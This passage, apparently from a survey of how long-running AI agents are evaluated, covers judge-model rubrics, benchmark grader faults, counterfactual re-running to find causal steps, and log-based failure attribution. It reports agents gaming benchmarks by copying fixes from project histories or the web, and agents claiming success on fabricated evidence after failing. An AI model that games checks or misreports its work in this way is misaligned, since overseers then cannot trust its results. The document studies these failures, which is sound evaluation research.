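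The rubric comparison used the web-page tasks. Three judge models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, graded how the agents had worked in the same 92 runs, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers measured agreement between the judges with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement) and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The average kappa between pairs of judges was 0.46 with eight criteria written by a language model and 0.60 with four written by experienced front-end engineers.

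The engineers tied each mark to something a judge could find in the log. For example, to earn a 4 for handling the design's colours and fonts, an agent had to collect them in a central file before building any components. The model's rubric instead used general labels from "Inadequate" to "Expert". Even with the engineers' rubric, the judges agreed much more on whether the agent had built and checked its pages (0.67) than on how well it had structured the components (0.34), which is more a matter of opinion.

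The comparison cannot separate the effect of the engineers' expertise from that of their rubric's form, which was half as long and more concrete. A language model asked for four observable criteria might have done just as well. Nearly all of the improvement came from Google's model, whose agreement with the other two rose from 0.44 to 0.65 and from 0.31 to 0.52. Agreement between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models rose only from 0.63 to 0.64.

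Judge models can also agree with each other and still be wrong, so Gupta and Chandwani compared the models' grades with an expert's preferences. The expert looked at 135 pairs of finished web products, without knowing which agent had built them, and chose the better one in each pair. OpenAI's Codex won 56.8% of its comparisons, Anthropic's Claude Code 55.1% and Google's Gemini CLI 31.1%. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, but both did significantly better than Gemini CLI. The judge models also ranked Gemini CLI last, but this supports the rubric only modestly, since a random ranking of three agents would put the same one last a third of the time.

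The expert and the judge models hardly agreed on individual runs, with a kappa of 0.08 for the finished product and 0.06 for the way the agent had worked. An evaluator might use such grades to compare averages over many runs, but could not rely on them to decide whether a particular run was good.

### AgencyBench and its simulated user

*AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found much closer agreement between judge models and people. Twenty experts wrote its 138 tasks, each with its own instructions, required files and rubric. The tasks are grouped into 32 scenarios, each with up to five tasks that build on each other. A scenario takes about 90 tool calls and a million tokens on average. In one, the agent builds the board game Gomoku and adds features to it task by task.

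Scripts run the finished game in a sandbox, click on the board and record the screen. One judge model grades the code and another grades the screenshots and recordings. The final score, from 0 to 10, is the average of the two grades. When a program can verify a task's result, the scripts apply the rubric directly.

Real users would comment on unfinished work, but collecting their comments for every run would be slow, so AgencyBench has a language model play the user. If an agent scores below the 60% pass mark on a task, the simulated user gives it feedback, such as which criteria it failed and why, and the agent tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. GPT-5.2 had the highest average score, 56.5%. Proprietary models averaged 48.4% and open-source models 32.1%.

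The researchers checked the simulated user on 50 runs. Four experts wrote their own explanations of the unmet criteria, and four others rated how closely the simulated user's feedback matched these explanations. The average rating was 4.69 out of 5. Experts also graded 50 tasks with the rubrics, and their agreement with the judge models, measured by kappa, was 0.93.

That figure conflicts less with the *LH-Bench* results than it appears to, because the AgencyBench experts applied the same rubrics as the judge models, while the *LH-Bench* expert gave a personal opinion of the finished pages. A rubric can be clear enough to apply consistently and still leave out what makes the product good.

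The simulated user is also unusually helpful because it names the failed criteria from the grading rubric, whereas a real client might say only that the game "feels wrong". Scores after feedback therefore show how well an agent fixes faults it has been told about. Claude Sonnet 4 both plays the user and grades the code, so a misreading of the rubric could affect both the feedback and the score.

### How graders fail

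A grader can reject correct work, and this can go unnoticed for years if people trust the benchmark. The tests in SWE-bench and its successors came from the original software projects, whose developers wrote them to confirm one particular fix, so the tests may reject a different fix that works equally well.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least 59.4% of them had serious faults in their tests or instructions. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so this percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other problems are sound, the 82 faulty ones make up 16% of the full set. Epoch AI estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were invalid, but noted that the figure depends on how strictly a reviewer judges them, which may explain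 part of the difference.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July, because of a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes them as too strict, too vague or misleading. OpenAI conducted both audits, and because it sells coding models, it has an interest in showing that some of their failures are the test's fault. However, the second audit contradicted OpenAI's own advice.

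#### Shortcuts

Graders can also accept work that the agent did not do. In its February audit, OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the official solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks, so the models had probably seen those tasks in training. Agents can also look up the answer during a run. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

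According to Hyrax (2026), a company blog, the coding-tool maker Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successful runs. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Even the lower score is surprising if 30% of the tasks are broken, because an agent that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score only 70%. Some broken tasks may have tests that are too lenient, and the model may remember solutions to others. Either way, the score includes successes that don't show programming ability.

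#### Rewarding appearance

An agent's output can meet many rubric criteria by looking professional. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) gave models 223 business problems in which the obvious approach was wrong. In one, a buyer offers to acquire a company but demands an answer within 48 hours. Models often calculated what the company was worth but missed what the deadline revealed about the buyer. The rubric has a gate for recognising the real problem, and the best model passed it on 27.9% of tasks. Answers that failed the gate still met about half of the other criteria. These tasks are much shorter than the runs discussed so far, but any long report could also miss the real problem and still meet many of the criteria.

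Gupta and Chandwani suspect a similar fault in their grading of teaching videos. People preferred the videos from Codex and Gemini CLI equally often, each in 34.2% of comparisons. The judge model chose Gemini CLI's in 47.8% and Codex's in 33.1%. The researchers think it probably gave too much weight to polish and too little to accuracy.

Vague criteria make this worse. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) warns against awarding ten points for a summary that is "clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise, and engaging". A grader has no rule for scoring a summary that is engaging but inaccurate, and good style can make up for errors. The guide recommends scoring each quality separately. It also warns against asking graders to verify something without giving them an answer key or saying how much to check.

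#### Testing the grader

Evaluators can catch many of these faults by grading work whose quality they already know. Vrdoljak and colleagues accept a grader only if the author's solution scores 100% and both the original code and a change that only adds comments score zero. They also wrote a different correct solution that the grader must accept for 35 of the 100 tasks, and a cheating solution that it must reject for 30, such as one that edits the tests or recognises the test inputs. They also hide the project's later history from the agent and cut off its internet access.

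Li, Li and colleagues give most of the weight to hidden tests that generate new and harder inputs, so an agent cannot pass by memorising the visible examples. These precautions show only that the grader applies its criteria correctly to the solutions the designers thought of, not that the criteria cover everything a user needs.

### A missing part is not a faulty step

A low step score implies an early failure only if the agent works through the requirements in order. An agent could just as well finish most of the job and then break it with one late change. Feng and colleagues write that their step scores reveal exactly where a run breaks. Because about half of the runs met less than 30% of the new requirements, they conclude that most failures happen early. To find out why runs failed, they had to read 50 of the logs, where they found agents repeating the same failing command, changing correct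 code because of a fault in the environment, and forgetting earlier constraints.

Repeated checkpoints can narrow the search for an error if a part worked at one checkpoint and failed at the next. They help less when the error has no visible effect at first. In the lodging case, a budget check could not have failed until the planner had costs to add up, more than ten steps after the lodging agent misread the price. Ten checks on the itinerary could return enough bits to identify one step among 150, but they would describe only the itinerary, and the misreading is only in the log.

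## Testing whether a step caused the outcome by re-running from it

To find out whether the lodging agent's misreading at step 73 caused the trip to fail, an evaluator can return the run to just before that step, change what the agent did, and let the run continue. If the change affects how often the run succeeds, the step made a difference.

### What "this step caused the failure" can mean

People may mean different things when they blame a step for a failure. The annotators of LongRCA Bench looked for the earliest decisive error that nobody repaired. Another dataset, TraceElephant, marks the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, according to a comparison by Zhang and colleagues. A developer watching the run live might notice only the first visible sign of trouble, such as an error message.

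Zhao and colleagues marked all three moments in their 1,184 failed command-line runs. In one run, an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository's folder failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. This was the decisive error. By step 6 the agent had committed itself to the wrong folder, which the annotators marked as the point of no return. It then wrote every page without seeing an error message. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when it tried to save its work and the terminal printed "not a git repository".

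Failed runs lasted a median of 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, the median point of no return at about step 12, and the median visible sign at about step 16. The median time available for a repair, measured within each run from the decisive error to the point of no return, was one step. In 39% of runs the decisive error was also the point of no return, while 20% stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

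Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a language model reading runs as they unfolded could flag failures before the point of no return. It flagged at most 8.7% of them in time.

Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after the point of no return. In 24%, the agent mainly tried to repair a problem it had misdiagnosed, for a median of 21 more steps. In 26%, it claimed success on fabricated evidence, usually after the point of no return. The end of a failed log can therefore contain many errors that had no effect on the result. In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error, so finding an error in a failed run is weak evidence that it caused the failure.

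Re-runs also cannot prove that a run has passed the point of no return. Zhao and colleagues call these runs only "empirically unrecoverable", meaning that they did not see the agent recover. In the website run, an agent restarted at step 10 might well check which folder it was in and move the pages. Failure is inevitable only if the value of the state, V(s), is zero, and even after 40 failed re-runs in a row, the true chance of success could still be as high as 7%.

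### The causal definition

Zhang, whose survey covers credit assignment for language models, defines the effect of an action by comparing it with a stated alternative. Let s be the state before the step, a the action the agent took, a′ the alternative, and ρ the rules for everything that follows. These rules include which agent continues, how long it may run and how its result is graded. The effect is

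Δ = E[R | s, a, ρ] − E[R | s, a′, ρ]

With a pass-or-fail outcome, this is the difference between two chances of success.

A step's measured effect depends on the alternative it is compared with. In the invented figures for the lodging case, the wrong note has an effect of −0.50 compared with a correct note, but −0.35, its advantage, compared with the agent's usual mixture of notes. The effect also depends on the continuation rules. With the verifier that catches half of the wrong notes, the first figure shrinks to −0.25. All three figures are correct, but they measure slightly different effects, so a claim about what a step caused is incomplete without the alternative and the continuation rules.

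Zhang's survey proves that evaluators can measure this effect if they can restore the state. They start two branches from that state, take a in one and a′ in the other, and continue both under the same rules. The average difference in outcome is then an unbiased estimate of Δ. Using the same random numbers in both branches can make the estimate more precise without changing the quantity being estimated.

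Comparing logs of past runs requires stronger assumptions than re-running does. The evaluator has to know every feature of the state that influenced both the agent's choice and the result. The agent must also sometimes have taken each of the two actions from that state.

### A case in which the log cannot show even the sign

The survey also gives an abstract counterexample in which you can't tell from a text log whether an action helps or harms. A short invented story has the same structure.

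An agent sends reports to clients, half of whom use program A and half program B. It sees which program a client uses in a screenshot, then always sends format A to users of program A and format B to users of program B, and every report opens. The log does not keep screenshots, so the history before each choice looks the same there. It shows the agent sometimes sending A and sometimes B, and every run succeeding.

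Suppose a developer wants to know whether sending format B is better than sending format A. The log fits two opposite answers:

| Client uses | What the log shows | If format B opens in both programs and A only in its own | If format A opens in both programs and B only in its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | Format A succeeded | Format B would also succeed | Format B would fail |
| Program B | Format B succeeded | Format A would fail | Format A would also succeed |
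| Average effect of B compared with A | Unknown | +1/2 | −1/2 |

If format B opens everywhere, switching from format A to format B turns failure into success for users of program B and changes nothing for users of program A, so the average effect is +1/2. If format A opens everywhere, the same switch turns success into failure for users of program A and changes nothing for users of program B, so the average effect is −1/2. More logs would not help, because the agent never sends the format that would distinguish the two cases. An evaluator who could restore the client's program and send the other format would learn almost immediately which case holds.

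Someone who knows the file formats could still guess correctly. A judge model that reads logs relies on the same kind of knowledge, and its judgements may be useful. Zhang treats them as predictions until someone has checked them against real continuations.

### How a re-run test works

A saved state is a stored copy of the environment and the agent at one point in the run. With saved states, the test has five stages:

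1. Restore the state just before the suspected step.
2. Replace the agent's action with the alternative.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end several times, and record how often it succeeds.
4. Do the same with the original action.
5. Repeat one of these branches without changing anything, to see how much the success rate varies by chance.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used this method to test whether language models can repair failed runs. The agents worked in a simulated back office for an online shop, where they issued refunds, cancelled orders and sent e-mails. The simulation is deterministic, so Canale and Soulis could rebuild any state by repeating the recorded actions, and they checked that every tool gave the same reply as before. Another model read the failed run and proposed one replacement action. The agent continued five times with the replacement and five times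 with the original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

Repeating the original action serves as a control, because an agent can recover without help. Canale and Soulis selected 62 failures that looked stable. When they restarted these runs from the first action that could not be undone, the agents succeeded 3.5% of the time on average. When they restarted from a random step and repeated the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without the control, a useless correction at such a step would have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

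One of their runs shows how much the choice of step matters. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It took 44 steps and failed because the e-mail to the customer was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models proposed corrections at three different steps:

| Step | Success after the original action | Success after a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 after looking up one order, 1 of 5 after looking up another |
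| 42, a refund | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 after changing the amount |
| 43, the e-mail | 1 of 5 | 43 of 45 after nine models' corrected e-mails |

Repeating the refund at step 42 leaves the agent free to write a new e-mail, and three of the five continuations succeeded. Repeating step 43 sends the faulty e-mail again, and only one in five continuations succeeded. The success rate with the faulty e-mail was therefore about 40 percentage points lower than with the agent's usual behaviour, and about 76 points lower than with a corrected e-mail. Changing the refund did harm because the original amount was right.

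Looking up an order at step 34, nine steps before the faulty e-mail, also helped. So a successful correction shows that the run could still be saved at that step, but not that the original error happened there. Canale and Soulis also distinguish an effective intervention from the earliest cause.

Five re-runs are too few for firm conclusions about one step, because the standard error of the difference can be as large as 32 percentage points. This uncertainty matters less in the study's main results, which average over all 62 failures.

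### What has to be restored

"Going back to step 73" can mean three different things. An evaluator can re-feed the text, giving the model the conversation up to that point as a new prompt. The evaluator can resume the model's exact state, including the stored intermediate calculations that it would otherwise have to repeat. Or the evaluator can restore the environment, with its files, databases and open web pages. Doing one doesn't accomplish the others. For example, a file the model created ten steps earlier may be missing even if the model has a perfect copy of its conversation.

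Small rounding differences can make a model give a different answer when it is re-fed the text than when it is resumed from its exact state. The order in which a computer adds numbers affects the last digits, and on a shared server this order depends on which other requests it is processing. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect on school-level maths problems. He stopped small language models at points where they had nearly chosen a different word fragment, tried both choices, and estimated which led to more correct answers. He did this twice by resuming the models' exact state and once by re-feeding the text.

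The two resumed versions had identical settings, including the random seeds. They still disagreed on whether the effect was positive, negative or zero in 9% to 23% of the estimates Matteson compared, depending on the configuration. The re-fed version disagreed with the first resumed version in 34% to 49% of estimates. Both disagreement rates fell to zero when Matteson used software that always adds numbers in the same order.

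Most of the disagreements were between zero and a small effect, and reversals were at most 6.2%. The errors showed no clear tendency in either direction, so an average over many steps would be nearly right. Picking out a single step is riskier, because when Matteson selected the choices with the largest effects, re-feeding often produced a noticeably different selection from resuming.

These were short answers from small models, so the percentages may not apply to an agent that works for hours, but evaluators still need to repeat identical branches. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), which presents a method for tracing failures, also reports how often a replayed agent chooses the same action as in the original run, because hosted models can vary even at their most deterministic setting.

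For most agent evaluations, restoring the environment probably matters more than reproducing the model's rounding. Rounding differences act much like the randomness that repeated runs already average out. A missing file or a changed price biases every re-run in the same direction, so more repetitions will not correct it.

### How many re-runs the test needs

To distinguish a success rate p₁ from another rate p₂, each branch needs about

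n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

re-runs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 60% against 30%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.09, or about 40 re-runs per branch. For 60% against 50%, it gives about 385.

The median run in LongRCA Bench has 145 steps, so running 40 continuations from the state before each step takes 5,800 re-runs. If a complete run costs $5 and the average re-run covers half of it, diagnosing one failure costs about $14,500. Comparing the results from each state with those from the next also produces false alarms. With 144 comparisons and a 5% false-positive rate, about seven would appear significant even if no step had any effect.

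A halving search is much cheaper. The evaluator first tests the state in the middle of the run. If the chance of success is still high there, the drop must come later, so the evaluator next tests the middle of the second half. If the chance is already low, the evaluator tests the middle of the first half. Eight rounds are enough for 145 states. They take about 320 re-runs and cost roughly $800 at the same price. If every state has a success rate of either 60% or 30%, and the evaluator draws the line at 45%, the chance that all eight decisions are right is roughly 80%.

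A halving search works only if the chance of success drops once and stays down. Otherwise it may settle on an early drop from which the agent recovered and miss the later one that mattered. In the compensation run, the agent succeeded in none of the five continuations after step 34 but in three of five after step 42. By step 42 it had issued all the refunds correctly, so less of the job remained to go wrong. Its chances apparently rose before the faulty e-mail reduced them again, although ten re-runs are not enough to be sure. Any long job with several difficult parts could follow this pattern. The search also helps little if the agent had almost no chance at the start, because there is no large drop to find.

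Shah deals with a related problem. His method returns to each step and lets the agent choose again from its usual range of actions, instead of supplying a correction. The agent also chooses again at every later step, so an unimportant early step can appear to have a large effect because restarting there gives the agent another chance at the important decision that follows.

He addresses this by selecting the latest step at which choosing again still has a statistically clear effect on the outcome. For a customer-service agent that looks up an order, decides to give an improper refund, issues it and writes a confirmation, the rule should select the decision, because issuing the refund is only a consequence of it.

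The rule recovered the planted cause in a synthetic three-step example. It would be less reliable in a long run because it selects the last step that appears to have an effect, so a false positive near the end would override a real effect earlier. The step it selects also depends on the number of re-runs, since more re-runs can reveal a weaker effect at a later step.

### When no single step is to blame

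Many failed runs may have no single step whose correction would have saved them, and in those runs even a perfect search finds nothing. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replay verified a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Across benchmarks, the share ranged from 0% to 87.4%. In some failures, the agent may lack the ability to do the task, so correcting one action only delays the next mistake.

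A run may contain more than one fatal error. Suppose a travel agent books the flight for the wrong day and also chooses a flat that exceeds the budget. Either mistake would be enough to make the trip fail, so if the evaluator corrects only one, the trip still fails because of the other. Testing one correction at a time therefore gives both errors an effect of zero, even though together they account for the whole failure.

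The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors, avoids this by considering every combination of errors. Let v(S) be the chance of failure when the errors in the set S are present and all the others are corrected. With n errors, the share of error i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of the other errors, including the empty set. In other words, the evaluator adds the errors to a perfect run in every possible order, records how much each one increases the chance of failure when it arrives, and takes the average.

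In the travel example, v is 0 with no errors and 1 with either or both. If the wrong flight comes first, it raises the chance of failure from 0 to 1. If it comes after the flat, the trip has already failed, so it adds nothing. Its share is

φ_flight = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

The flat has the same share by symmetry, and the two add up to the whole failure.

Shah discusses the opposite case, in which the run fails only if both errors occur. Correcting either one prevents the failure, so testing them one at a time gives each an effect of 1, for a total of 2. The Shapley value again gives each one half. This divides responsibility fairly in both cases, but it isn't enough to plan a repair, because the developer has to fix both errors in the travel example and only one in Shah's. The developer needs the success rate for each combination of errors to tell which case applies.

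Shah tested this on a synthetic three-step run that could fail only if two specific steps both had errors. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about zero for the third. The three shares added up to 0.909, compared with a true total of 0.91.

The number of re-runs grows quickly with the number of suspected errors. An exact calculation for n parts needs 2ⁿ combinations, according to Zhang's survey, so ten suspected errors give 1,024 combinations, or about 41,000 re-runs at 40 per combination. Shah reduces this number by sampling random orders instead of trying them all. Some combinations may also make no sense in a long run. If correcting an early step takes the agent to a different airline's website, the evaluator cannot sensibly repeat a later click from the original site.

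### DoVer

One way to reduce the number of re-runs is to have a language model read the log and suggest what went wrong, then re-run only to test its suggestions. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for teams of agents in *DoVer*, mainly using Magentic-One, a framework in which a managing agent plans the work and instructs other agents, such as one that browses the web.

The system first divides a failed run into attempts, each starting with a new plan, because a single run may contain several plans that failed for different reasons. For each attempt, a language model identifies a suspected step and writes a correction, which is either a new plan or a clearer instruction from the manager. The system then re-runs the attempt from that step three times with the correction inserted.

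A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three continuations succeed. Otherwise, another model checks whether the agents followed the correction and made progress. The hypothesis counts as refuted if at least two continuations followed the correction without meaningful progress. If the agents did not follow the correction reliably, the test is usually inconclusive.

The tasks required agents to find information and answer questions. Two of the three sets came from Who&When, and the third contained the easiest level of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants:

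| Tasks | Hypotheses tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, from AssistantBench | 72 | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| Who&When, from GAIA | 99 | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

In one refuted case, the agents had to find the arrival time of a particular train. The model reading the log attributed the failure to the web agent not finding a data file, but the agent had already opened it. When the system told the agent to open the file, it did so, and the run failed again. A developer who trusted the original explanation could have wasted a day improving the file search.

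The inconclusive cases also helped identify problems with the agents' tools. Some agents could not follow a correction because they had no tool for scrolling to the bottom of a page or could not process PDFs properly. After Ma and colleagues fixed these tools, the system solved three cases that had been inconclusive. In such runs, the agent failed mainly because it lacked an ability, so a better instruction would not have been enough.

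However, some of the "validated" hypotheses may reflect spontaneous recoveries. Canale and Soulis point out that earlier replay methods, including this kind of repair test, do not report a paired control in which the agent repeats its original action. If an agent has a 28% chance of recovering from a given point, as in the back-office simulation, it will succeed in at least two of three continuations 19% of the time, which is more than the share of validated hypotheses in either Who&When set. The recovery rate for these agents may be much lower. Canale and Soulis cite another study in which unguided re-runs repaired only 6.9% of failures, and at that rate only about 1% of useless corrections would pass the test.

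A correction can also help for reasons unrelated to the suspected error. For example, a detailed new plan may help the agents get past a problem that the original instruction did not cause. Canale and Soulis limit this by allowing only one replacement action and removing most free text from it, so the model cannot include a list of instructions for the agent.

Ma and colleagues also found that several different corrections could each make the same failed run succeed. A developer can therefore choose the easiest one. But if a benchmark accepts only one step as the right answer, a model could propose a correction that works and still score zero.

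### What cannot be re-run

Re-running from a step requires preparation before the failure happens. The published Who&When logs contained only the agents' messages, which weren't enough to restore the runs, so Ma and colleagues had to run the tasks again with software that saved a checkpoint at every step. They describe adding checkpoints to an existing agent framework as substantial engineering work, and systems whose agents work at the same time would need still more.

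An agent may also take actions that change things outside the evaluator's control, such as sending a message, paying an invoice or deleting a record in another company's system. Restoring the agent's own files does not undo these actions, so 40 re-runs from before a payment could produce 40 payments. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), an overview of agent testing, lists such side effects among the difficulties of testing complete systems and notes that current testing tools offer little support for replaying failures.

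Simulated services avoid the damage. The refunds and e-mails in the back-office experiments existed only inside the simulation, and Shah excludes real tools with side effects from his method. A developer can also record the replies of real services and play them back, but this works only as long as the agent makes the same requests. The test deliberately changes an action, which may lead the agent to make a request that has no recorded reply.

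Live websites have the same problem. If the lodging agent had used a real booking site, the flat might have been sold or its price might have changed by the time anyone investigated. A saved copy of the page would show the old price, but the agent could not use it to run a new search.

When a re-run is impossible, an evaluator can ask a model to predict what would have happened. *CausalFlow* (2026), which replaces steps and checks whether the failure turns into a success, can use such predictions in place of real continuations. Predicting takes fewer resources than re-running and does no harm, but the prediction may be wrong, so the evaluator still can't be sure whether the step caused the failure.

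Other people are the hardest part of a run to restore. A client who has read a wrong quotation will remember it and may distrust the corrected one. Evaluators can reset a simulated client before each re-run, but the test then measures how the agent's action affects the simulated client, who may be more patient than the real one.

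## Finding the decisive step by reading the log

When re-running a job is impossible or too expensive, an evaluator can give the log of the failed run to a judge model and ask which step caused the failure. The judge's answer is only a prediction, but it is far cheaper than a search by re-running. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) paid an average of $1.59 per log to have Claude Opus 4.8 read each log once. The median log was 100,000 tokens long.

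### The three basic procedures

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, each with a label naming the responsible agent and the decisive step. In 126 of the runs an algorithm had put the team together, and these runs last ten steps at most. The other 58 come from the hand-designed Magentic-One system and average 52 steps, with a maximum of 130. Zhang, Yin and colleagues used the dataset to test three ways of questioning a judge model:

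- **All at once.** The judge reads the complete log and names a step.
- **Step by step.** The judge reads from the beginning and decides after each step whether the decisive error has just occurred. It stops at the first yes.
- **Halving.** The judge decides which half of the log contains the decisive error, then divides that half in the same way until one step remains.

Reading step by step is vulnerable to false alarms. A judge that wrongly stopped at 5% of harmless steps would reach the lodging agent's note at step 73 only about 2% of the time. In the halving procedure, one wrong choice rules out the right answer for good. A judge that chooses the correct half 90% of the time would get all four rounds right on 66% of ten-step runs, but all eight rounds right on only 43% of 150-step runs. Reading everything at once avoids both problems, but the judge has to pick one step out of a lot of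 text.

Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, ran the three procedures with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on half of the dataset. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, ran them on the full dataset with newer models, including Qwen3.8-Max. The table shows how often the judge named exactly the labelled step:

| Procedure | GPT-4o, short runs | GPT-4o, long runs | Qwen3.8-Max, all runs |
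|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 14.8% | 6.9% | 15.8% |
| Step by step | 20.6% | 13.8% | 23.4% |
| Halving | 22.2% | 4.6% | 37.5% |

A random guess would be right more than 11% of the time on the short runs, and GPT-4o did little better when it read them all at once. Qwen3.8-Max looks no better in the same row, but 46.7% of its answers were within one step of the label, so it may often have recognised the error and miscounted the steps.

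Frontier models do better with simple prompts. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step in 52.4% of the short runs and 35.7% of the long ones. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.0% and 39.3%. The percentages imply a sample of only 28 long runs, so the two models differ by a single run there.

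Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Deng and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro read each log all at once, and it found 14.7% of the labelled steps. Zhang and colleagues, who built LongRCA Bench, tested the lighter DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same 184 runs, also reading all at once, and it found at least 30.4%. Differences in the prompt or in how the judge counts steps can matter more than the choice of model.

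### Scores on LongRCA Bench

LongRCA Bench has 1,140 failed runs from five sources: 685 trip-planning jobs, 177 web tasks, 128 software repairs, 108 tasks with simulated consumer services and 42 command-line jobs. All the failures arose in ordinary work, without planted errors. The runs average 156 steps, and half of the runs continue for at least 48 steps after the decisive step. 28.4% continue for more than 100.

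A method has to identify the decisive step and the responsible role, meaning an agent's job in the team. Zhang and colleagues score the two answers separately. They tested their own method, RCTA, and five existing ones, all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge model. One of the existing methods, ECHO, arranges the log at several levels of detail and has a panel of model analysts vote.

| Method | Right role | Right step | Within five steps |
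|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 26.2% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| Step by step | 22.2% | 5.3% | 16.9% |
| Halving | 23.0% | 3.4% | 13.3% |
| ECHO | 27.5% | 13.2% | 24.7% |
| FALAT | 19.0% | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| RCTA | 51.1% | 24.1% | 37.4% |
| Always the commonest role | 40.3% | – | – |

#### How much of the drop is due to length

With the same judge model, the five existing methods found the right step in 30.4% to 36.4% of the Who&When runs, compared with 2.8% to 13.2% here. RCTA's accuracy was 41.8% on Who&When and 24.1% here. The two datasets also differ in their tasks, in how the agents work together and in what counts as a step, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

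Longer runs also make the test harder because there are more steps to choose from. A random guess would be right about 10% of the time on Who&When and about 1% on LongRCA Bench. ECHO's 13.2% on LongRCA Bench is therefore a larger multiple of chance than any of the Who&When scores.

Within LongRCA Bench, the effect of run length is mixed. ECHO found 27.9% of the labelled steps in runs of up to 63 steps but only 6.1% in runs of more than 220. RCTA's share fell from 34.8% to 18.6%, then rose to 23.6% in the longest group. The length groups contain different kinds of work, which also affects accuracy a good deal. RCTA did best on software repairs, at 38.3%, even though these are the longest runs, with an average of 287 steps. It found 18.8% on trip-planning runs, which average 166 steps.

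The amount of text in a log may matter more than the number of steps. In the trip-planning and consumer-service runs, all six methods did worse on the third of logs with the most text than on the third with the least. The number of steps after the error had no consistent effect.

#### Naming the role

RCTA names the responsible role correctly in 51.1% of cases, but that figure overstates its skill because some roles are responsible far more often than others. Always naming the most common role for that source, without opening a log, would be right 40.3% of the time. This rule has a slight advantage because its most common roles come from the same runs on which it is scored, but it still beats all five existing methods.

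RCTA's lead over the rule comes mainly from trip planning, where responsibility is spread across seven roles. RCTA scored 41.2% there and the rule scored 25.4%. In the software repairs, RCTA led by less than two percentage points. In the consumer-service runs, where the agent that takes the actions was responsible in 89 of 108 cases, both scored 82.4%.

### Retrieving candidates and checking instructions

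RCTA addresses two weaknesses of having a judge read the log only once. The judge may miss the important step in a long log, and it may attribute the failure to an agent that faithfully carried out a bad instruction.

The method first cuts the log into segments of at most 80 steps. A model summarises each segment and lists steps that might be relevant to the failure, and another model call combines the summaries into an outline. The software then retrieves the original text of up to 80 listed steps. For each step written by an agent that carries out or checks work, it also retrieves the last instruction that agent had received. In a final call, the judge compares the step with the instruction and decides whether the error was already in the instruction or began with the agent.

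In one software repair, an instruction at step 27 called for a new parser but did not include connecting it to the function that lists installed packages. The annotators marked this instruction as the decisive step. With each of four judge models, RCTA found the step and the five other methods missed it.

Zhang and colleagues also measured where RCTA fails, using a fixed sample of 200 runs. The retrieved text included the labelled step in 63% of runs, but the judge named it in only 28%. Better retrieval would therefore solve only part of the problem, since the judge often chose another step even when the retrieved text included the labelled one.

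Retrieving the instructions helped in the cases it was designed for. In 41 sampled runs whose labelled error was in an instruction, removing this retrieval lowered accuracy from 51.2% to 24.4%. In 39 other runs that contained instructions, removing it did not change accuracy. Over the full sample, removing any one component of RCTA lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 6 points, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

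The method is also inconsistent. In three repeats on the same 30 runs, it scored 27%, 30% and 43%, and any two repeats named the same step in only 50% to 57% of runs.

A stronger judge model helps only to a limited extent. On the 200-run sample, RCTA scored 27.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17.0% when it read the whole log at once. In 56 of the 200 runs, none of the six methods found the labelled step with any of the four strongest judge models.

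### Following the error back to its source

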